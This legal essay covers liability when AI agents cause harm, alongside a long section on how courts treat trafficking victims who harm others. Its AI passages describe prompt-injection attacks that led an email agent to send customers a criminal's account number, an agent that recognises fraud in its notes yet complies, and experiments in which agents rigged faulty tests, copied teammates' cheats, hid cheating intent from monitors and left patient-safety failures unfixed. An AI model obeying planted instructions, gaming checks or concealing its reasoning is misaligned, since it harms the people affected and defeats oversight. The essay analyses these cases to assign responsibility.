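### When an agent's act counts as the company's own

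If a human clerk had carelessly sent the false payment details in case B, the insurer would normally have to pay under *vicarious liability*, however well it had supervised him. The doctrine requires a relationship such as employment, a civil wrong by the worker, and a close connection between the wrong and the job. It does not apply to the email agent, because only a legal person can commit a civil wrong, but it still covers an employee who uses an AI agent carelessly at work.

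Agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others, comes closer, but it too was written for human beings. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent agrees to act under someone's control, while software does not. In their example, an agent is authorized to spend up to 100 dollars and spends 150. A human agent may have to pay the extra 50 dollars himself, but software has no money, so someone else has to bear the loss.

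Courts can still borrow the rules on authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz distinguishes actual authority, which comes from a company's instructions and settings, from apparent authority, which exists when a company's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A company can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly keeping the benefit.

The insurer never gave its agent actual authority to send out a thief's account number. But if the agent had been sending customers genuine payment details for a year, the sixty who paid could argue that it had apparent authority and that following its instructions counted as paying their premiums. They would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and if they succeeded, the insurer could not bill them again. The argument would be much weaker if the agent had never written about payments before.

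### *Moffatt* and the rulings since

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, although the airline had called its chatbot a separate legal entity. The chatbot had suggested that a customer could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline did not allow. According to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, the tribunal held that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The customer received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline's website gave the correct rule on another page, but Business Law Today notes that the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a site against another.

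The decision does not bind any court. It is also only a partial guide to case B, because nobody had tampered with the chatbot and the error was the company's own, whereas the insurer in case B can blame a criminal.

Courts have since ruled both for and against AI companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a company whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The supplier of an AI system may therefore be liable for what the system does, as well as the business using it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a bereaved mother pursue product liability claims over the design of a companion chatbot. The same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case about a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because the reader had seen warnings that it makes mistakes. The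 first two rulings did not decide whether the companies were liable.

### Carelessness and the criminal in the middle

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out what someone suing for negligence over AI has to prove: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, caused her loss by doing so, and could have foreseen that sort of loss. The main difficulty for the customers in case B is that a criminal's actions came between the insurer's carelessness and their loss.

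English law does not usually make people pay for a stranger's crimes. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema in Scotland and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners were not liable, because nobody had told them that intruders had been starting fires there. The result might have been different if they had known.

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on AI harms, an official attempt to apply such principles to AI. The taskforce is a group of lawyers chaired by a senior judge and supported by the Ministry of Justice. The statement covers harm that the defendant did not intend, and it does not bind the courts. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) lists the statement's six authors.

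Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that developers and deployers are very likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It also reports that they are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the harder it is to hold them liable for misuse.

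Case C is misuse in this sense, so the host would probably escape liability unless it had ignored clear signs of fraud. A prompt injection fits neither conclusion neatly. A bad actor caused the emails in case B, but he was not the agent's user, and the agent sent 4,000 messages without anyone at the insurer approving them. The insurer's position is weak on either view, because it could have foreseen this kind of attack and stopped the agent from changing payment details without approval.

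The developer has no contract with the insurer's customers, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or property damage. A claimant usually needs a special relationship with the defendant, such as the one between an insurer and the people it bills. The insurer may therefore have to compensate its customers first and then claim against the developer under its contract with the developer.

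California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's bill, AB 316, added the section, which has been in force since January 2026.

It is simple but limited. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. A Californian insurer in case B could not argue that the agent did it, but could argue that a criminal did it in a way the insurer could not have foreseen. To answer that, the customers would need evidence of how well known the attack was.

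### A weakness that nobody can fully remove

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in a post on securing its Atlas browser that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view that month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can stop an SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but language models don't separate the two internally. The centre advised companies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage.

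In tests that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, the security firm Gray Swan used only strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded about one time in twenty, and attackers who could make ten attempts succeeded about one time in three. Newer models may well resist better, but even a low failure rate adds up in a public inbox. If each hostile email independently had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

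A developer can argue that an incurable weakness in its system lowers its duty, because nobody should have to do the impossible. An injured customer can answer that anyone who knows a system will sometimes obey strangers should take more care with it. Both arguments are partly right because they concern different precautions.

A formula from an American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), helps to separate them. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

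B < P × L

Suppose the insurer's agent has a 5 percent chance each year of falling for an attack that costs customers 120,000 euros. Having an employee approve every message that changes payment details would reduce the chance to 1 percent, preventing an expected loss of 0.04 × 120,000 = 4,800 euros a year. If this check costs 2,000 euros a year, the insurer is careless to do without it. Replacing the agent with staff might cost 300,000 euros and prevent an expected loss of only 6,000, so under the formula the insurer would not have to do that.

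These figures are invented, and a real court would seldom have such exact ones, but the result doesn't depend much on them. If the model cannot be made safe, the developer is not careless merely because an attack got through. Precautions outside the model also become more valuable, and the deployer controls most of those, including what the agent can read, whom it can write to and which actions need approval. The developer still has to use the defences that exist and warn its customers plainly. A warning alone should not be enough if the developer also sells a ready-made email agent with every permission switched on.

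Foley & Lardner, an American law firm, thought it unclear whether failing to test a system against prompt injection would count as negligence, a product defect or something legislatures have yet to define. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, another law firm, expects that running a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may look reasonable today but could look negligent once better practices are common.

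### Defective software in the European Union

Under product liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends this liability to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an agent in use before then stays under the older rules.

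Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use and any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. They can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. They must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely, though the company can rebut this presumption.

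Under Article 13, a company's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If an outsider plants instructions that make a defective home assistant delete a family's photographs, the manufacturer owes the family full compensation, even though the outsider committed a crime. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the outsider. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation.

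The rule helps only after she has proved a defect. A manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect resistance to an attack that no company can fully prevent. That argument has some force if the product asks for confirmation before deleting anything, but very little if it doesn't. The directive's defence for undiscoverable defects will be harder to use. It depends on whether the state of knowledge allowed anyone to discover the defect, even if nobody could fix it, and the industry has been discussing prompt injection for years.

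None of this would recover the 120,000 euros in case B. The directive compensates individuals for death and injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The sixty customers lost money by paying the wrong person, which is not on that list. They would have to rely on contract, negligence or apparent authority, which the directive leaves to national law. The rule that deals most clearly with manipulated products therefore does not cover one of the most common harms a manipulated email agent can cause.

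### Two ways of adapting the law

*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes sorting such cases by what the log shows. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of how people act together by fitting their plans to one another. Yao uses this analysis to find the step at which the agent left the task a person had given it, but doesn't claim that AI agents share plans in Bratman's full sense.

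When someone controls an AI system step by step, Yao treats the system as a tool subject to ordinary product law. In "collaborative planning", the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent advises and the person acts. In "autonomous drift", the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. To classify a harmful step, a court would look in the log for a human goal, the steps connecting that goal to the harm, the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without confirmation.

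In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The payment was a means to his goal, so this is collaborative planning. But because he had not approved the payment, Yao would look to the companies that let an agent make such a commitment without asking. In a case of drift, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

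None of Yao's four cases involves planted instructions, and the scheme gives a doubtful answer for case B. No chain of steps connects answering customers' emails with sending them a thief's account number, so the emails look like drift. The developer would have to pay, even if the insurer had ignored the developer's advice and given the agent access to every customer. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard works better here. It would require records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and confirmation before any action that is irreversible, financially significant or likely to affect third parties. The 4,000 emails would have needed approval. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions, and that users may click "approve" out of habit.

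In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that the law needs less change than many scholars suppose, because AI largely resembles other products and courts already deal with the features that seem new. For example, a patient who gets worse after treatment may not know whether the doctor or the disease is to blame, and medical malpractice law has ways to handle that uncertainty. Herbosch proposes targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturer is liable for such a defect however careful it was, while a claimant alleging a design defect often has to show that a safer design was feasible.

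The comparison with medicine helps when an agent makes a mistake, but it fits prompt injection less well because attackers, unlike diseases, can study the defences and adapt to them. Better training data does not fully solve prompt injection, because the weakness comes from how language models read text and affects every copy, so it looks more like a design problem. Herbosch's general approach still works despite this objection. A claimant in case B could point to an approval step for payment details as a safer design, and would not need to invent a perfect model. Courts can reach that result under existing law without first deciding whether the agent drifted.

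### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Many of the people were women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves, and some were children. Grok posted the images on X under its own name. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

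Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, held the users responsible. He wrote in early January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He was partly right, because the users chose the photographs and wrote the requests, and as controllers they should answer for what they did. Britain's government responded partly by promising to bring into force an offence of creating or requesting such images.

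Regulators also looked at the company. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the EU's rules for large platforms. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Some of the women depicted sued, and one argued that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed. Opening an investigation or a lawsuit does not establish that a company broke the law, but everyone who took these actions rejected the idea that punishing users would be enough.

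They were right to. The taskforce's test for misuse is mainly whether the company could have prevented it. X first limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, then announced it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. If the company could introduce that block in January, it could probably have done so before launching the feature. The requests were also public and often openly sexual, so xAI cannot say, as the host in case C can, that a believable story deceived its system.

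The hotel cases support the same conclusion. A hotel that only rents out a room provides the place where someone else commits the abuse, whereas xAI's software made the images and X distributed them. American platforms may also struggle to use Section 230, which protects them against claims over information that *someone else* provided. That is hard to say of an image the company's own system generated, even though the user supplied the photograph and the idea.

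### A deployer's own agent: the Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that the exchange's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

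The thieves are the offenders, but a customer who suffered a loss could ask what Binance owed without finding them first. A court would want to know why the tool could reach anything valuable, who could give it instructions, and whether moving a large sum required approval from someone the tool could not influence. If the attackers took over the tool by stealing an employee's password, the case would be about ordinary security. If they planted text for the tool to read, the exchange would have to explain why it gave the tool that access when this weakness was so widely known.

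The attackers' skill is only a limited defense for Binance. A company may not have been careless if it lost to a state-backed group that spent months preparing. But a firm that holds billions for other people is an obvious target for such groups, so under the Hand formula it owes far more care than the insurer in case B. If it could lose 6.3 billion dollars, a precaution that lowers the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 6.3 million dollars a year.

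### Dividing the loss in case B

The outsider owes the customers all 120,000 euros, but nobody has found him. The other parties' shares of the loss should depend on the safeguards. The percentages below are illustrative, and courts could reasonably choose others.

In both versions, each of the sixty customers lost 2,000 euros, and ten of them paid even though their bank had warned them that the account name did not match the insurer's. A court could reduce those ten customers' compensation for contributory negligence, which, according to the taskforce's statement, can lower a claim but never defeat it. If the court reduced it by 30 percent, the ten would bear 6,000 euros between them, and the two companies would have to divide the remaining 114,000.

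In the case with weak safeguards, the developer warned that planted text might mislead the agent and supplied an approval step for payment messages, but the insurer switched that step off to save time. A court might put 90 percent of the companies' share on the insurer. In the case with strong safeguards, the insurer kept the approval step on, but a fault in the developer's software let the agent skip it. The developer might then bear 75 percent of the companies' share. The insurer would still bear some of it for letting one agent write to every customer in a single run.

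| Who bears the loss | Weak safeguards at the insurer | Strong safeguards at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | €102,600 | €28,500 |
| Developer | €11,400 | €85,500 |
| Ten customers who ignored warnings | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Total | €120,000 | €120,000 |

The split matters little to the customers, who can claim the full 114,000 euros from the insurer. The insurer then has to recover the developer's share, and how much it can recover depends on their contract. If the contract caps the developer's liability at 20,000 euros, the insurer pays 94,000 in the second version, even though the developer was mostly at fault. The cap does not bind the customers, but they may have no claim against the developer for a purely financial loss.

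Suppose instead that both companies took every reasonable precaution and the attack succeeded anyway. Neither company was careless, so the customers cannot recover their losses through a negligence claim. Unless they can rely on their contract or on the agent's apparent authority, the sixty customers bear the loss from a weakness that both companies knew about and profited from.

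## Judging mixed cases: victims who harm others, and agents that recognise the harm

The woman in case A streams for a webcam house, and the man who runs it also tells her to recruit a friend. She sends the friend the same kind of offer that brought her there, knowing by now what it leaves out. A court that sees her only as a victim or only as a trafficker overlooks either what she did to her friend or the man's order to do it.

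### Trafficked women on trial for trafficking

In 2020 UNODC examined 53 cases from 16 jurisdictions in which women took part in sex trafficking while traffickers were exploiting them or afterwards. Most of the cases came from UNODC's own database, and many were from Argentina, the United States and Europe, so they cannot show how common the problem is worldwide.

Most of the women held junior roles. They recruited and trained newcomers, watched them at work, placed advertisements and collected the money, usually while still selling sex for the trafficker. Some wanted relief from their own exploitation, some wanted the trafficker's affection, and others saw no choice but to obey. Very few were trying to rise in the organisation.

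UNODC's main conclusion was that traffickers use such women to shield themselves from prosecution. Victims can describe these women to the police because the women recruit them and take their earnings. During a raid in Argentina, one woman went to stand with the other victims, and officers moved her to the suspects. In a Canadian case, a woman told the police that she alone had done everything and that her boyfriend, the trafficker, was not involved.

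Outside Argentina, courts seldom applied the non-punishment principle to these women, and some never mentioned it. A South African woman explained that her trafficker would let her go home only if she found a replacement, and he confirmed this. The court still convicted her of all but one of the crimes it convicted him of, without considering why she had recruited anyone.

Argentina's law exempts trafficking victims from punishment for any crime that results directly from the trafficking. Its federal criminal appeal court applied the exemption to a woman who had recruited girls from her home town for a man she had met when he paid her for sex. The trial court had convicted her because she had stopped selling sex six months earlier and, in its view, nobody forced her to help him. The appeal court found that she could stop only because he supported her, and that she had gone from victim to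 recruiter on his orders without ever being free to choose. But it refused the exemption to another woman, whose exploitation had ended six years before she started working for a trafficker.

The Dutch Supreme Court took a stricter view in 2018. A woman whose boyfriend lived off her prostitution had watched over other women and pressed them to earn more. The court told judges to consider how the trafficker coerced the defendant, for how long, how dependent she was on him, what offence she committed, what she stood to gain and how freely she acted. It then upheld the woman's conviction, reasoning that being coerced into exploitation does not directly lead a person to exploit others.

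The list is sensible, but the reasoning is too broad. The South African woman had to exploit someone else to secure her own release.

### A child's death in The Hague

At the end of 1999, a girl of about thirteen came from India to The Hague to work in a couple's home. She worked up to twenty hours a day for little or no pay, often slept on a sheet on the floor, and had no residence permit. The wife beat her every week and sometimes ordered her to beat other household staff.

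In 2004 another couple joined the staff with their baby daughter. The wife came to believe the child was bewitched and had the staff mistreat her. One day in January 2006, she telephoned orders for another assault. The young woman passed them on and took part, and the child died that night, aged 22 months. Dutch lawyers know the case by the child's first name.

The employers were the first people in the Netherlands convicted of trafficking for forced labour. The young woman was convicted too, and in 2010 an appeal court sentenced her to five years in prison for manslaughter, earlier assaults and perjury. The court rejected her defence of duress, holding that she could have been expected to look for a way to spare the child even if that angered her employers. It also declined to apply the non-punishment principle, because the killing was very grave and was not directly linked to the work she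 was forced to do.

That link is too narrow. Nobody had trafficked her to hurt a child, but the order came from the woman who had beaten her for years, and the court that tried her employers had found her totally dependent on them. If the birth date later accepted in a civil case is right, she was nineteen when the child died and had lived in that house since she was about thirteen. The court trying her needed to ask what she thought would happen if she refused, and whether she could have called for help while her employer was out.

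The child also has a strong case. She could not protect herself, and a rule that excused everyone who feared a beating would have left her with no protection from any adult in the house. That justifies a demanding test, and perhaps a conviction if the young woman had a safe way to refuse, but not treating the order as unconnected to the young woman's captivity.

She initially lied to investigators, but she was also the first to tell them what had happened. The day before her release from prison in 2008, the government declared her an undesirable alien, and it refused her the residence permit meant for trafficking victims who help the police. The wife was sentenced to eight years and the husband to two, but they fled to India and served neither sentence.

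### From abducted child to commander

Dominic Ongwen was about nine when the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted him on his way to school. He became one of its senior commanders, and in 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 war crimes and crimes against humanity, including murder, rape and sexual enslavement. According to JURIST's *ICC sentences former rebel commander to 25 years in prison* (2021), he was the first person the court had tried who was also a victim of some of the crimes he committed.

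The judges rejected duress because he faced no immediate threat and could have left, as other commanders had, but instead rose in rank. He had also committed some of the crimes in private, where threats from the group's leader could not have had any effect.

Ongwen's past came up again at sentencing. The defence asked for 10 years, the prosecution for 20 and the victims for life imprisonment, Africanews (2021) reports. A prosecutor quoted by The National said that Ongwen's time as a child soldier did not reduce his culpability but warranted a significantly shorter sentence. Two of the three judges chose 25 years, and the third wanted 30. Human Rights Watch (2021) explains that his personal circumstances led the court to reject a life sentence that would otherwise have been appropriate, though the court did not accept duress or diminished mental capacity as mitigating factors. In 2022, the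 appeal judges upheld the convictions unanimously and the sentence by a majority.

The prosecutor held that Ongwen's past did not lessen his guilt but was a reason to punish him less. Mele's example of Beth, who was brainwashed into new values, helps explain how both can be true. The rebels shaped Ongwen before he was old enough to resist, so he had less chance than most people of becoming someone who would refuse to take part. But as an adult commanding troops, he still had opportunities to stop. His childhood explains how he became a commander, but it doesn't show that anyone forced him to order a particular attack.

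### Promoted captives and coerced teenagers

The same problem can arise on a smaller scale in scam compounds. A man might write fraud messages under guard for six months and then become a team leader who sets quotas and reports slow workers, whom the guards beat. The ASEAN guideline and the UN resolution of June 2026 both cover acts directly linked to the trafficking, but neither settles whether his reports to the guards qualify.

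A court should judge the periods before and after his promotion separately, because the promotion does not make him guilty of the messages he wrote as an ordinary captive. His new title proves little if he was still locked in at night. For the later months, investigators would need to know whether he earned commission, had a phone or could go out alone, and what happened to team leaders who protected their workers.

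Children can also become both victims and offenders without leaving home. In March 2025 Britain's National Crime Agency warned about online groups, made up mostly of teenage boys, that coerce girls as young as eleven into harming themselves or abusing their siblings. The FBI issued a similar warning about violent online networks that month.

English law gives such a girl little protection. Section 45 excludes most serious sexual offences, and blackmail over pictures is not enough for duress, so she depends on the prosecutor's discretion unless someone has also threatened violence. Her brother or sister needs protection either way, but convicting her is a poor way to provide it when the person giving the orders is still online.

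A boy who was once blackmailed may go on to blackmail others for status in the group. If nobody has threatened him for months and he picks his own targets, his earlier abuse may explain his behaviour and should affect his sentence, but it no longer compels him.

### What the courts weigh

Control at the time of the act usually matters most. The Argentine court excused the woman whose dependence had never ended and convicted the one who had been free of exploitation for six years. Judges can miss control if they look only for violence. In two of UNODC's cases, Californian courts required proof of threats or force, although the statute also covered people who had merely been persuaded.

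A victim's rank is weaker evidence of responsibility than it seems, because traffickers choose whom to promote and may choose the person most afraid of them. Rank counts for more when it brings real power, as it did for Ongwen. The kind of benefit also matters. A woman who recruits someone so that she can stop seeing customers gains only part of the freedom she should already have had, whereas one who takes a share of the newcomer's earnings is making a profit.

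Courts also ask whether the defendant could have left. They should ask separately whether she could have spared the other victim while staying, for instance by passing on a warning, because a person who cannot leave may still be able to do less harm.

The gravity of the harm is a good reason to expect a defendant to take greater risks before obeying, but it is not evidence of how free the defendant was. The court in The Hague came close to treating it as proof that the young woman could have refused.

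### Full excuse, lesser charge or lighter sentence

In a 2013 ruling on trafficked defendants, the English Court of Appeal said that compulsion can reduce a victim's blame to different degrees. If it removes the blame entirely, the prosecution should stop. If it only reduces the blame, a trial may be right, but the sentence should be lower. In other cases, the trafficking has nothing to do with the crime and is only an excuse.

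Prosecutors can bring a lesser charge as a middle option between a full excuse and a lighter sentence. A woman who collected money for a trafficker might be charged with handling the proceeds of crime instead of trafficking. The conviction then matches her role more closely and carries a lower maximum penalty. But a frightened defendant may plead guilty to the lesser charge even though she had a complete defence to both.

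A lighter sentence can make a large difference. In another South African case, a man received life imprisonment for trafficking girls. His co-defendant was a child when her own sister handed her to him. She had fed the later victims and sent them to him when her sister was away. She was 24 at sentencing, and the judge gave her a suspended sentence of twenty years, so she did not have to serve it in prison. But she had already spent almost two years in custody, and the court ordered her immediate deportation.

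Her case illustrates Mullally's objection that a lighter sentence alone does not satisfy the non-punishment principle. Mullally is right about acts that trafficking directly caused. The objection is weaker where a court finds that the defendant had a real choice and chose to offend, because the principle doesn't cover that offence. Her past can still reduce her sentence.

Judges therefore need to decide whether a defendant has an excuse before they consider the sentence. If the prosecution has to disprove that a trafficker forced a woman to act and hasn't done so, she should be acquitted, however serious the charge. A court that is unsure may be tempted to convict her and be lenient, but doubt about whether she was forced is not a reason to treat her as partly to blame.

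Some courts have counted past exploitation against the defendant. An Australian judge reasoned that a woman who had been trafficked herself "should have known" not to treat others that way. She did know what it was like, but she may also have learned from it that this was how the business worked. Lengthening her sentence on this ground punishes her more because someone else trafficked her.

### The friend in case A

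On the facts given, prosecutors should not charge the woman in case A with recruiting her friend. The man gave the order while he controlled her account and held her debt. She had no rank in the house, and there is no sign that she profited.

The message differs from the streaming in that she might have been able to slip in a warning, or make the offer sound so poor that her friend would refuse. Investigators should find out whether he read her messages and what he did to women who failed to bring anyone. If he checked every word, she had no more choice about the message than about the streams.

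English law would leave this result to the prosecutor's discretion, because the section 45 defence does not cover trafficking and duress would fail as it does for the streaming. If prosecutors proved the offence, a jury might have to convict her even if it believed everything she said about the man.

If he had taken 500 euros off her debt for the message, she should still not be charged, because she would only have gained a step towards leaving. If he had only suggested the message, and she had known she could safely ignore him, a lesser charge would be fair. A trafficking charge would be justified if she had taken a tenth of her friend's earnings, or had kept recruiting after paying him off and moving out. Her own exploitation should then reduce her sentence to the extent that it explains what she did.

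The friend is a possible trafficking victim and should be assessed as one, whatever happens to the woman who sent the offer. The man can be convicted of trafficking the friend even if the woman is never charged.

### An agent that identifies the harm and complies

Suppose the agent in case C writes in its working notes that the story about a course is probably false and that the messages look like preparation for fraud, but still writes the messages.

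A similar note written by a person would be strong evidence that they knew of the harm, though a trafficking victim who acted out of fear could still be excused. The agent had no such fear, so its note suggests a fault in how people built or supervised it.

Whether the developer or the host is at fault depends on how often the agent complied with requests it recognised as likely fraud. Imagine that it described 200 requests this way over a month. If it complied with 150 of them, the developer had trained it to spot fraud but not to refuse. If it refused 190 and complied with ten, the training mostly worked, and the next question is whether the host should have stopped those ten. A simple program could have searched the agent's notes for such warnings and held the requests until an employee had reviewed them. The host could not have used this check if the agent had never noticed the fraud.

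The note does not make the host an accessory, because it is possible that nobody there read it. That changes if an employee reads the notes after a complaint and leaves the subscriber's account open. The host is then answerable for what its employee knew, and its claim that the subscriber deceived it becomes much weaker.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour, so investigators should not treat the notes as a confession. They can test a copy of the agent, as in case B, this time with and without the signs of fraud. If the copy notices the signs whenever they are present but complies as often as it does without them, its safeguards are not acting on what it detects.

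Courts also need to avoid giving developers a reason to stop their agents from recording suspicions of harm. In 2025, researchers trained models while penalising reasoning in which a monitor detected a plan to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to do so. If every recorded suspicion became a reason to hold developers liable, they might likewise end up with agents that continue to cause harm without recording what they suspect. A company that keeps candid records and acts on them should be in a better legal position than one whose agent writes nothing down.

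### Influence without an attacker

An agent can also break a rule when nobody has lied to it or planted instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade rigging the code to pass the test and told agents to report the problem if they could not finish the task.

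Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some gave the acceptance as their reason, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat cheated themselves. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the system had accepted anything, but once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent cheated despite the warning.

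The 94 percent figure shows that how an agent behaves when tested alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. It is not an estimate of how often agents cheat at work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model.

Nobody in these experiments corresponds to a trafficker, because the teammate gave no order and made no threat. The closest to a responsible party is whoever set up an automatic check that accepted bad work and then showed the result to every other agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a deployer whose agents copied a cheat could not easily argue that any model would have done the same. However, other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than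 one of OpenAI's models.

Agents in teams may also notice harm and leave it for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

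With the most capable model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. The researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would miss sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Some agents explained the harm away or left it to a colleague.

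The explanation held up less well in a second task, a news recommender, where the most capable model showed the smallest gap. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. Still, their remedies are easy to adopt. The most reliable was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any agent's work, and to give the team a written safety specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

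The insurer in case B could have divided the job among four agents: one to read the outsider's email, one to draft the messages, one to check the addresses and one to send the messages. The drafting agent might note that the account number is new but leave the matter to the checker, which looks only at addresses. Asking which agent was to blame would be pointless, since each did the task it was given. The insurer would have designed a process in which no agent or employee had the job of checking the account number.

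## Putting a wrong decision right and compensating those harmed

A court may convict a defendant before learning that she was a trafficking victim. By then she may have lost a job or a home because of the conviction, and the people who lost money through her act may still be waiting to get it back. To clear her name, she needs *vacatur*, a court order that sets a conviction aside.

### The Trafficking Survivors Relief Act

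President Trump signed the Trafficking Survivors Relief Act on 23 January 2026. According to CCRC's *Federal expungement for survivors of human trafficking* (2026), it is apparently the first American federal law that expressly lets courts expunge a conviction (remove it from official records). All but three states already had a similar law for trafficking survivors, but a state law cannot clear a federal record.

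The U.S. Congress's *Trafficking Survivors Relief Act* (2026) lets survivors apply for relief from old convictions as well as new ones. They pay no fee and face no deadline, and they can apply even if the trafficker was never arrested. That last rule would have helped the defendant in Garut, whose former husband died before standing trial.

To have a conviction vacated, an applicant must show that two things are more likely than not:

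- the offence was not a "violent crime"
- she committed it as a direct result of having been a victim of trafficking

The judge must consider a sworn statement from a clinician or an anti-trafficking service. If the statement is credible and no other evidence is readily available, it is enough by itself. Prosecutors have 30 days to object, and if they do, the court must hold a hearing. A judge who refuses the application must give written reasons, and the applicant can appeal. But under the Act a court "may" grant relief, so proving both points does not guarantee it.

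The Act offers three forms of relief. Vacatur replaces the conviction with an acquittal and removes the whole case from official records. Expungement can remove the record of an arrest that never led to a conviction. A sentence reduction shortens a prison term but leaves the conviction in place. The Act also adds a defence for people awaiting trial, who can establish duress by showing that they were trafficking victims at the time of the offence.

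| Federal offence | Vacatur | Expungement of arrest | Shorter sentence | Trial defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a violent crime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violent crime, no child victim | No | Only if no conviction stands | Yes | Yes |
| Violent crime against a child | No | No | No | No |

### People forced to take part in abuse on camera

For this purpose, a violent crime is an offence that has the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as one of its elements. Freedom Network USA's *Summary and Analysis of the Trafficking Survivors Relief Act* (2026) explains that courts decide this from the definition of the offence, not from what the defendant did. In 2022 the Supreme Court applied a nearly identical definition in a case where the defendant's accomplice had shot the victim dead. It still held that attempted robbery is not a crime of violence, because a person can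 attempt robbery without using or threatening force.

A woman whose trafficker made her perform on camera could therefore ask a court to vacate a federal conviction for distributing obscene material or moving the proceeds, since neither offence requires force.

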